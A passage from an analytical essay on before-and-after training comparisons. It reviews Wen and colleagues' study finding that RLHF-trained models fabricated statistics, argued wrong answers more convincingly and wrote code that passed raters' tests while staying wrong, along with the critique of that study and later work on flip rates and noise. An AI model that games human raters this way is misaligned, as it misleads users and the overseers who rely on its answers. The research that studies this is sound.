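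This objection applies fully to comparisons of the overall false positive rate, which is calculated from a different set of wrong answers before and after training. It is weaker against the both-wrong set, where each question appears on both sides of the comparison. Medical statisticians would like to have such a set when they study patients' quality of life in trials where some patients die. *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* explains that comparing the survivors of two treatments is misleading if the treatments affect survival. One remedy is to compare only the patients who would have survived under either treatment, but nobody can identify them because each patient receives only one treatment.

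The statisticians then have to rely on assumptions. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, which analyzes a trial of remote care, assumes that the care never causes a death that would not otherwise have occurred. In the both-wrong set, a wrong answer plays the part of a surviving patient, so the equivalent would be to assume that training never repairs a wrong answer. A transition table does not need this, because both models answer every question and the analyst can list the both-wrong set item by item. (The list could differ on a second run, though, since the models' answers can vary.)

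Statisticians disagree about how useful a comparison within such a group is. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes the approach of Frangakis and Rubin, who argue that the treatment a patient gets does not affect whether they belong to a group defined by the outcomes under both treatments, so analysts can treat membership like a characteristic measured before treatment. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* reports Stensrud and Dukes's objection that nobody can observe who belongs to the group when the treatment decision is made.

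Both arguments also apply to the both-wrong set. The comparison within that set is fair, and the 23-point rise in Table A is a real change in verdicts on a fixed list of questions. But a developer can't compile that list before training, and a user with a new question can't tell whether it would belong there. The rise therefore doesn't predict how much more often users will be misled.

The list of questions also changes with the later model. Wen and colleagues trained two later question-answering models from the same earlier one, using different reward models. The earlier model's false positive rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. The change in questions may not fully explain this difference, because the raters' overall error rate on the earlier model also differed (42.9% and 40.8%), which suggests that the sampled questions or the raters were different. Still, a comparison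 of two training methods should use the questions that the earlier model and both later models got wrong.

An analyst can also avoid selecting on the later model's results by tracking every question the earlier model got wrong, including those whose answers training repaired. Trial statisticians do something similar when they score a death as zero quality of life, so that patients who die remain in the comparison. Of the 100 questions that the earlier model got wrong, the number with an approved wrong answer rises from 40 to 52 in Table A and stays at 40 in Table B. This count treats every repair as a success, even if the rater disapproved of the new answer. It excludes broken answers, which were correct before training and need a separate count.

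## What has the main human study found about wrong answers before and after training?

Wen and colleagues released their experiment as a preprint in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They used about 150 hours of human judging to compare three pairs of models from before and after training, two on reading questions and one on programming problems. In every pair, raters approved a much larger share of wrong answers after training, even on questions that both models got wrong. Critics later found serious faults in how the reading models were trained. These faults don't change the raters' verdicts, but they make it less clear that ordinary preference training would have the same effect.

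### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, the one with the Belphins, the model picks one of two options and argues for it. Wen and colleagues made the earlier model by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 531 example answers with arguments. They then trained two later models from that earlier model, each with its own reward model.

The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 examples to predict the judgments of people who had no time limit when evaluating arguments about reading comprehension questions. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply. Chatbot Arena is a widely accepted source of human feedback, so the general reward model is closer to everyday practice.

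The programming problems come from the APPS collection, and the earlier model for them is DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on the collection's reference solutions. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how raters check code. Raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and the researchers designed the reward to imitate this. A program earns 1 if it passes the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests are those that most of the earlier model's programs passed.

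This crude reward, based on two easy tests, matched the raters' verdicts quite well, and better than the full set of tests did. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between one rater and another.

### The raters and their pay

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, gave each ten practice arguments, and kept 35. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly students, and kept ten after dropping those who pasted in chatbot answers or wrote careless tests.

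Programmers had ten minutes per program, versus three minutes per reading answer, and could run the program on their own tests. Both tasks used the same blinding and the same 50% threshold for approval.

The pay scheme matters a little for the verdicts. A programmer earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong one at 75%, and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. "Unsure" therefore never paid better than a guess at 75%. The researchers chose this to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. Since "unsure" counts as a rejection, the scheme probably turned some rejections into approvals at 75% confidence. But it applied to both models' programs, so it can't explain a difference between them by itself.

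### Sampling by correctness

Wen and colleagues selected 250 questions. They drew 200 from those the model answered correctly both before and after training and those it answered wrongly both times, balanced between the two sets. The other 50 were questions where the answer changed from wrong to correct or from correct to wrong. They then reweighted the responses.

This design uses most of the expensive human judging on questions where training doesn't change whether the answer is correct. It provides little evidence about wrong answers that become right or right answers that become wrong, because those changes cover eight of the transition table's sixteen cells but share only 50 questions.

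An even split would put 100 questions in the both-wrong set. The published false positive rates aren't whole percentages, so they can't come from one verdict on each of exactly 100 questions. Either the set was a different size, or some answers received more than one verdict.

### The published results

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
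| Raters' error rate, all answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, both-wrong set | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in false positive rate (points) | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4 points, according to Wen and colleagues' summary chart.

The raters' error rate is the share of verdicts that disagree with the gold label, so it covers both rejected correct answers (CR) and approved wrong ones (WA). After training with the task-specific reward, it reached 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. (Raters who answered "unsure" about a correct answer count as mistaken, which makes the figure look a bit worse than it is.)

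The paper's formulas for the error rate and the false positive rate contain a mistake: they use the symbol for the training reward where the accompanying text describes a human verdict. Taken literally, they would measure how often the reward model or the two simple tests were wrong. The text is evidently right, because the researchers state that their main results use only real humans.

The increase in errors probably wasn't caused by a few gullible raters. Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models and found that 71% of raters did worse on the later model with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% in programming. Paired tests across raters gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. These test whether the typical rater did worse, not whether the typical wrong answer became more persuasive.

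Lack of effort doesn't explain the results either. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes on both models' answers. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### What the rates reveal about the cells

The paper gives no joint counts, so nobody can fill in the sixteen cells from it, but the published rates do limit the values those cells could hold.

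Start with the margins. Approval counts CA and WA, the error rate counts CR and WA, and accuracy counts CA and CR. If you add approval to the error rate and subtract accuracy, everything cancels except WA, which remains twice. Hence

$$
\Delta \mathrm{WA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\,\text{approval} + \Delta\,\text{error rate} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}\right),
$$

where Δ stands for the change from the earlier to the later model, in percentage points of all questions. For the general reward this gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3. Approved wrong answers therefore rose by 9.3 points and approved correct answers by 0.1. Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers.

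For the other two comparisons, the paper describes the change in correctness as small. If there was no change, approved wrong answers rose by about 14 points in programming, while approved correct answers stayed the same. With the task-specific reward, under the same assumption, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved correct answers fell by 4.8. Each point of accuracy gained would shift half a point from approved wrong answers to approved correct ones, so a small change in accuracy would change these figures only slightly.

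These figures are still only margins, so on their own they can't show whether the extra approved wrong answers are all broken ones, as in Table B of the previous section. The false positive rates rule that out because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

For the task-specific reward, when both models answered wrong, raters rejected 59.0% of the earlier model's answers and approved 65.1% of the later model's. These add up to 124.1%, so raters must have rejected the earlier answer and approved the later one (WR→WA) on at least 24.1% of the questions. The share can be at most 59.0%, because raters rejected only that many of the earlier answers. The same calculation gives between 23.5% and 53.3% for the general reward and between 18.3% and 47.9% for programming.

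So raters started approving wrong answers to questions whose earlier wrong answers they had rejected, and more questions moved that way than moved back. The exact number that moved in each direction is unknown. With the task-specific reward, anywhere from 0 to 34.9 of the 100 questions may have moved back, from WA to WR.

How much of the rise in approval these moves explain depends on the share of questions that both models got wrong. If that share was 40%, a net flow of 23.5% of those questions would be 9.4 points of all questions, which equals the entire rise in approval with the general reward. If it was 30%, the flow would be about 7 points, and other changes would have to account for the rest of the rise.

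None of the paper's four measures isolates the answers that went from correct to wrong, or those that were correct both before and after training. A reader therefore can't tell how many approved correct answers became approved wrong ones (CA→WA), or how much more readily raters accepted the answers that stayed correct.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to find out what had changed. In the reading task, both models made up evidence, but the later model did it better. One question asks what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong option, that publishers would end up with more money. The earlier model offered a vague argument about savings. The later model quoted studies and figures, among them a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy, which the researchers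 classify as fabricated evidence. The rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". (A gain for the UK economy wouldn't show that publishers gain, even if the figure were right.)

The later model also contradicted itself less. In one case, the earlier model spent most of its argument on option A and then defended option B, and the rater noticed. The later model picked the same wrong option and defended it throughout. Its arguments still contained faulty causal reasoning, but it was harder to spot.

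In programming, the later model's wrong programs often passed every test the rater wrote, usually three to five, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The model never saw those tests during training, but it was rewarded for passing simple tests of the kind raters write, so passing the raters' tests is close to what it was trained to do.

The later model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one pair, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later model's passed only 26.8%. Raters could easily find the error in the earlier program because it was in a short, separate function. The later program was full of nested loops, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. The transition table records such a question as WR→WA. It doesn't show that the approved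 program was further from working than the rejected one, because the gold label marks a program correct only if it passes every test.

Raters also took the shortcut of scanning for code that would fail on unusual input. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program referred to the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the rater caught the error. The later model's program included the check and passed five of the rater's tests, but it was still incorrect.

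These examples show how a verdict can change while the answer stays wrong, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each pattern was. The figures for helper functions and complexity are more reliable because they summarize the wrong programs as a group.

### Training on true correctness

To test whether any further training makes a model more persuasive, whatever it rewards, Wen and colleagues trained additional models on the gold label. The reading model earned a reward only for the correct option, and the programming model only for a program that passed all its tests. Raters then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions.

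Correctness rose this time. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the rewards that imitate human judgement. This supports the researchers' view that flaws in those rewards caused the earlier results. It also shows that their training code could improve a model when the reward was right.

The comparison has a weakness on the reading task, though, because the gold label covers only the choice and this model got no reward for a good argument. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". Raters will approve few wrong answers from a model that argues badly, but they will also approve fewer of its correct ones. A better comparison would have used a model rewarded for both correct choices and clear arguments, to test whether raters can learn to trust a clearer model without also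 trusting its mistakes.

The programming result is easier to interpret because the program is the whole answer. On that task, raters became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticized the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of ICLR 2026. An earlier version was posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025. The three had meant to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code for the reading task with the general reward. Without human raters, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rises during training and accuracy slips.

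The study's trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that nearly always gives the same letter is correct when that letter happens to match the answer key, so whether it is correct has little to do with the story.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to two features of the code. The model in training received only the opening of each story, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama-2-7B can take in 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not nearly this much. The critics asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened text still contained enough to settle the question. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories. (When it had the full stories, GPT-4o picked the correct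 answer 95% and 92% of the time, so its judgement is probably decent.)

The other problem is that the reward models never received the story. They were given only the question, the options and the argument, so they couldn't check quotations and could only score how plausible the argument sounded. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer, and being right didn't reliably raise its reward, so it is not surprising that it learned to argue well for a guess.

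The comparison arm doesn't quite fit this account. If the reading model trained on true correctness saw the same shortened stories, it improved on questions that it mostly couldn't answer from the text. It may have learned from the questions that the opening does answer, or from hints in the wording of the options.

The critics then repaired the setup. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, which required a switch to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before it chose an answer, instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (Their training curves run from 36% to 70%. A starting point so far below a coin toss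 suggests that some of that rise came from learning to finish the reply in the required format.)

This large difference undermines the general claim that training on human preferences does not change how often answers are correct. The repaired training must have turned many wrong answers into correct ones, whereas the original training produced no net gain in correct answers.

### What the critique leaves open

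Higher accuracy doesn't mean that raters would catch the remaining errors. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and the false positive rate on the both-wrong set could rise while accuracy improves. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so nobody knows whether raters would have approved more of those wrong answers than before. The critics argue, plausibly, that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people in this way. But they measured exploitation as reward going up while accuracy goes down, and wrong answers can become more convincing without any fall in accuracy.

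One of the critics' own checks also complicates their claim that the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy was entirely due to the missing text. They kept the newer model and the new instructions but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story clearly explains most of the gain in correctness. But the original pattern did not return, so the choice of model or the instructions must matter as well. The critics didn't test which, because each full-length run took eight high-end processors about three days.

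Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three comparisons. For the task-specific reward, they rely on the code, which leaves out the story in the same way. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might push a model towards dense, unreadable code. However, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The 18.3-point rise in programming is therefore more credible than the two reading results, although it comes from only ten raters.

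### The reply from the original researchers

Members of the original team respond in the LessWrong version of the critique that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model that researchers build with a known defect to study its effects. They still call the result unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded deception. On the shortened stories, they reply that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies have less computing power than the largest laboratories. They left the story out of the task-specific reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long article.

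That last argument is only partly convincing, because the raters in this study had the passage and could search it for a quotation even when hurried, whereas the reward model had nothing to search. The response also cites earlier experiments in which the judges lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the text.

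The reply also differs from the paper, which presents the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention that the stories were shortened or that the story was missing from the reward. A reader of the paper would have assumed that the model had a fair chance to learn the right answers. Both sides accept that rewarding human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They disagree about whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training, and the critics have the stronger case on the reading task.

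No one appears to have repeated the human study with the repaired training. The nearest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compares a model before and after RLHF on other tasks. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase, and misleading language also became more common, including empty rhetoric and unsupported claims. These results are consistent with the findings of Wen and colleagues. But the paper measures satisfaction and misleading language as separate rates for each model, so it can't show whether the same wrong answers went from rejection to approval.

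## How often does training repair some answers and break others?

We can't tell from the rates that Wen and colleagues published how many correct answers broke during training. Other researchers have counted breakages directly by following each question from an earlier model to a later one. They find that when accuracy changes by a few points, many more answers have usually changed in both directions, often with 5% to 15% of questions going from correct to wrong. But almost all of this work tracks correctness without using raters, so it fills in the four blocks of the transition table (both correct, both wrong, repaired and broken) but not the cells inside them.

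### From image classifiers to language models

The usual measure is the negative flip rate, the share of all test items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues defined it for image classifiers in 2020. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those flips went each way, switching from one copy to the other would make 5.2% of the images newly wrong and leave accuracy unchanged. Even replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 made about 3% of the images newly wrong.

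Yan and colleagues note that a developer can get a negative flip rate of zero by keeping the old model. The rate therefore means little without the accuracies of both the old and new models, or the number of repaired answers.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language models. They trained BERT, a small model from 2018, on tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. On that task, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but broke 2.82% of the items. Repairs minus breakages equal the change in accuracy, so the larger model also repaired about 3.17%. Even retraining the same BERT with a new random seed broke between 2.3% and 4.2% of items on four tasks.

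In later work on larger models, *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also counted items where the new model replaced one wrong answer with another. They reason that people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so a new mistake can confuse them even if the old answer was no better. In a transition table, such an item may fall in WA→WA or WR→WR and look unchanged.

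For summaries and other tasks without a single right answer, Echterhoff and colleagues score both outputs by their similarity to a reference text. They count any drop in the score, however small, as a negative flip. This differs from correctness as the table uses it, because a slightly less similar summary may be just as accurate.

### Which kinds of training, and which subjects

Harmon and colleagues did a much larger count, comparing nearly 30 trained models with their starting models on 12 public benchmarks that cover close to a hundred subject areas. All the questions are multiple-choice, and a program checks the chosen option against the answer key, so the flips are changes in correctness only.

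Here are some of their totals, in percent. They include a correction for lucky guesses, which lowers both columns by the same amount and so hardly affects the difference between them.

| Training | Later model | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
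| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
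| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests. For Llama 3.1, this tuning broke 10.8% of answers and repaired 11.4%, so accuracy barely changed even though about 22% of answers switched between right and wrong. Reasoning training from a base model gave the best balance of repaired to broken answers, except in Qwen2.5 Math Instruct (discussed below). When developers added reasoning training to a model that already followed instructions, the results ranged from almost no change (INTELLECT-2) to severe losses (OpenMath2). Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained this range in the runs with large amounts of data.

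Training tends to break fewer answers in larger models. Instruction tuning broke 8.5% of answers for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 6.7% for the one with 32 billion. For the s1.1 models, the figure fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. Repairs also fell, probably in part because larger models have fewer wrong answers to repair.

The differences between subjects are bigger than those between model sizes. Instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 repaired 19.3% of the mathematics questions and broke 7.3%. In the group labelled "culture", it repaired 3.9% and broke 25.3%. That group contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, which is too few to show a general decline in cultural knowledge.

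Some answers count as broken for reasons other than ordinary errors. Qwen2.5 Math Instruct 7B broke 21.4%, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a Python program, where the grading software could miss them. A human rater who saw the right answer in the code might well approve it. The transition table would then show a CA→WA that the rater appeared to miss, even though the grading software made the mistake.

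Similarly, Harmon and colleagues suspect that many repairs reflect better use of existing knowledge rather than new knowledge, because a base model often needs a carefully built prompt to produce answers it has already learned. They gave the base models worked examples to teach them the answer format, which should have reduced this effect.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. Most of the models are public releases, and a comparison of two releases reflects everything the developer did between them.

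### What happens between the first and the last model

Reasoning training often uses verifiable rewards, which a model earns only when a program confirms that its final answer is correct, with no human rater or imitation of one involved. This training also causes models to get some questions wrong that they previously answered correctly.

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 reasoning models with their base models on three benchmarks. Some were trained with verifiable rewards and others on worked solutions. The average share of broken answers ranged from 6.1% to 16.0% across the models. Still-1.5B scored 48.3% on a set of olympiad problems before training and 48.4% after it. Training broke its answers to 8.6% of the problems, so it must have repaired its answers to 8.7%.

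The same researchers also trained three models themselves, each in two ways, and saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages) along the way. They then counted the questions that some checkpoint had answered correctly and the final model got wrong. Averaged over three benchmarks, these made up between 20.5% and 32.3% of all questions. (The paper's abstract describes such figures as shares of the final errors, but its definition and tables use all questions.)

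Those averages probably overstate the forgetting. One of the benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question. If a model made a new random guess at each of eight checkpoints, it would get 65% of the questions right at some point and wrong at the end. The reported figures there are 39% to 56%, so guessing could explain much of that. On the olympiad problems, where lucky guesses are much rarer, the figures are 15% to 19%, which is better evidence that models lose solutions they once had.

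A further experiment supports this. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem in a 2024 mathematics competition, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over all eight. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 points. If the checkpoints differed only by luck, it should not matter which of them supplied the answers. (The competition has few problems, which is why the researchers left it out of their comparison of the 13 models.)

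A transition table built from only the first and last models doesn't show how answers changed in between. A question whose answer went from wrong to correct and back to wrong is in the both-wrong set, but it would have counted as a repair if the developer had stopped training while the answer was correct.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, call the two-way movement correct-set turnover. They trained a model to answer questions about images, again with verifiable rewards. Its validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of questions it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising.

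The climb in losses is less alarming than it sounds, because the set of questions a model has ever solved can only grow. When accuracy is flat, each question solved for the first time adds one to the count of losses. Random variation between tests would also make the count rise.

Another of their figures has the same weakness. Qin and colleagues went back to training questions the model had mastered, meaning every answer it wrote was correct. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), the new answers were a mix of right and wrong. But a model that writes eight answers per review, the number in the paper's standard setup, and gets each right 97% of the time would produce at least one wrong answer in 22% of reviews without having forgotten anything.

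Their controlled experiment is more convincing. The training method compares the answers to a question with one another, so a mastered question, one the model always answers correctly, gives it nothing to learn from. Updates from other questions can still damage its answers to that question. To test this, the researchers started from one saved model and brought back the same mastered questions either at once or after a delay. As the delay grew from 5 steps to 40, retention fell further behind that of the questions reviewed at once, a pattern that random variation would not explain.

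Some of the damage also seems avoidable. When Qin and colleagues used about 2% of the training prompts for reviews, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 64.06%, compared with 60.25% without reviews.

If training breaks some correct answers even when a program rewards correctness, preference training probably breaks some too. These studies can't show how many it breaks, or how many of those errors a rater would miss.

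### When a judge prefers the earlier answer

In *FlipGuard*, the work closest to preference training, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a model on example answers. They then applied either PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, or direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no reward model.

They count a negative flip when a judge prefers the earlier model's answer to the later model's. The judge is a reward model or one of two large language models, because the test sets contain thousands of questions, too many for human raters. The flips therefore track a proxy for human approval, and nobody checks whether either answer is correct.

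For DPO on UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference data, the three judges gave these results:

| Judge | Prefers the earlier answer (negative flip) | Prefers the later answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55.9% | 39.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.1% | 37.6% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.7% |

The judges disagree even on whether training helped. The later model loses by 16 points under the reward model's scores but wins by 13.5 points when Llama 3 is the judge. Ties explain some of the spread in the first column, since the reward model almost never gives them, but they can't explain why the judges favor different models. Across all four datasets and both methods, the negative flip rate ranges from 19.4% to 55.9%.

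A larger problem is that such a flip doesn't show whether the later answer is worse or just less pleasing. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for the toughest questions in the world. The earlier model lists some, and the later one avoids a direct answer. The later reply is less helpful, but it needn't contain anything false. A judge might also prefer the earlier answer because the later one has a new error, or because it is correct but long-winded. The later answer might even correct a mistake, and the judge might still prefer the mistaken version.

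A transition table would put these last three cases in different cells, while the negative flip rate counts them all the same. If a rater approved every answer, the cells would be CA→WA, CA→CA and WA→CA. The example also shows that a judge who prefers the earlier answer may still find both acceptable.

Zhu and colleagues did measure correctness, but on other questions. After DPO on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.87% to 5.45%. These totals put limits on the cells of the transition table. At least 34.4% of the problems must have gone from correct to wrong, and at most 5.45% can have gone from wrong to correct. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 47.02% to 63.90%. PPO lowered GSM8K accuracy much less, to 34.57%. Llama 3 preferred the DPO model on UltraFeedback, and that result would not have alerted a developer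 to the drop on GSM8K.

To reduce negative flips, FlipGuard adds a penalty during training on examples where the earlier model seems to do better. The penalty pulls the later model back towards the preferred answer. With DPO on UltraFeedback, this cut the negative flip rate from 39.9% to 31.9%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and brought GSM8K accuracy back up to 24.72%. Applying the penalty to every example brought GSM8K accuracy to 24.03%, so targeting the flips contributed little to the recovery in mathematics.

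### Correctness and human verdicts on the same item

A limited search found no study that reports correctness and human verdicts together for each item, before and after preference training. Wen and colleagues collected both but published only summary rates.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models against a language-model judge. It measured correctness at both ends by recording whether each model knew the answer before training and auditing its answers afterwards. To check the automatic grading, it also had three crowdworkers label each of 200 items without seeing any grader's verdict. Of 52 answers that the answer key rejected and the audit accepted, the crowdworkers called 44 right. A transition table that used the key as the gold label would count those 44 as wrong answers that raters approved.

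## How much of the movement between cells is noise?

Noise in a transition table comes from mistakes in the gold labels, randomness in the model's answers, and differences between raters. For example, the 44 correct answers that did not match the key would land in the wrong cells, where they would look like errors that raters missed.

Random variation in answers and verdicts creates movement between cells in both directions. It inflates the total movement in a table but leaves the net flows about right on average. Gold-label mistakes are more serious because they can also shift the net flows.

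### Why chance inflates gross flows but not net flows

Take a question that both models answer wrongly. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen rater approves the earlier model's answer, and *q* the same for the later model's answer. Two different people judge the two answers. The item moves from WR to WA if the first rater rejects and the second approves, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*. It moves from WA to WR with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The difference is

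$$(1-p)\,q - p\,(1-q) = q - p.$$

The expected net flow is therefore exactly the change in the chance of approval, however much raters disagree. (If the model writes a new argument on every run, *p* and *q* can cover that as well. Each is then the chance that a fresh argument gets past a random rater.)

The gross flows, however, can be large even when training has changed nothing. With *p* = *q* = 0.4, each flow has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so among 100 such items we would expect 24 in WR→WA and 24 in WA→WR. An analyst who looked only at WR→WA could easily mistake those 24 for an effect of training.

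In any single table, the two flows cancel only approximately. For these 100 items, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7, so 28 moves in one direction and 20 in the other would not be unusual.

The 24% is also the worst case for an average approval rate of 40%, reached only when every item has the same chance of approval. Items on which all raters agree never flip. If half the items have an approval probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.7, the average is still 0.4, but the expected flow in each direction drops to 15%. More generally, if raters approve a share *a* of the answers and two raters' verdicts on the same answers have a correlation of *r*, each flow is (1 − *r*)*a*(1 − *a*). Wen and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.63 between raters on the programming task. If that holds for approve-or-reject verdicts, and raters approve half the programs, a second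 round of judging the same programs would move about 9% of them from rejection to approval and another 9% from approval to rejection.

This also helps in interpreting their results. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the published rates are consistent with anywhere from 24.1% to 59.0% of the both-wrong questions being in WR→WA. If every wrong answer from a given model were equally likely to get past a rater, the expected shares would be 38.4% in WR→WA and 14.3% in WA→WR. Errors on some questions are probably harder to spot whichever model makes them. If so, both shares would be lower but would still differ by 24.1 points.

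When correctness can change too, noise still cancels from every net flow if training changed nothing, because each cell has the same expected count as its reverse. If training did change something, rater noise can scatter the change over several cells. Suppose training reliably corrects a group of wrong answers, and raters approve 20% of the wrong versions and 80% of the correct ones. Then 64% of these items land in WR→CA, 16% in WR→CR, 16% in WA→CA and 4% in WA→CR. Approval still rises by the right amount (64% − 4% = 60 points), but WR→CA alone understates the number of repairs.

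### How much answers and verdicts vary on their own

Even when a model is set to pick the most likely next word every time, its answers can differ slightly between runs, because the software that runs it isn't perfectly repeatable. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran four models twice with this setting on 902 school mathematics problems, each in several wordings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about evenly in both directions.

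With random word choice switched on, 6.6% of repeat answers from one of their models, Qwen-3 8B, to questions about common misconceptions differed in correctness. When the researchers also reworded the question, the figure rose to 17.2%. So if the prompt changes between testing the earlier model and testing the later one, the new wording could account for many of the flips. A change in the testing software can have a similar effect. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about models that predict how an environment will behave, found that revising the evaluation code changed which tests the same model passed.

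Developers more often publish how much a total score varies between runs, and those figures can be misleadingly small. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, tested each model three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. However, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how run-to-run variation in a total depends on the individual questions. If a model answers question *i* correctly with probability $p_i$, independently of the other questions, the variance of its score over *N* questions is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ divided by *N*. Turned around, this gives

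$$\text{expected share of flips in each direction} = N \times (\text{standard deviation of the score})^2.$$

On a test of 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of one point (0.01) implies that about 10% of the answers would go from correct to wrong on a rerun, and about 10% from wrong to correct. The most variable test in the Jais report has 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, which also works out at about 10% each way. (Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so this is a rough figure too.)

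Total scores on small tests can also vary a lot between runs. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the same eight programming contests and rated them on a chess-style scale. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 on its first run and 1,483 on its third.

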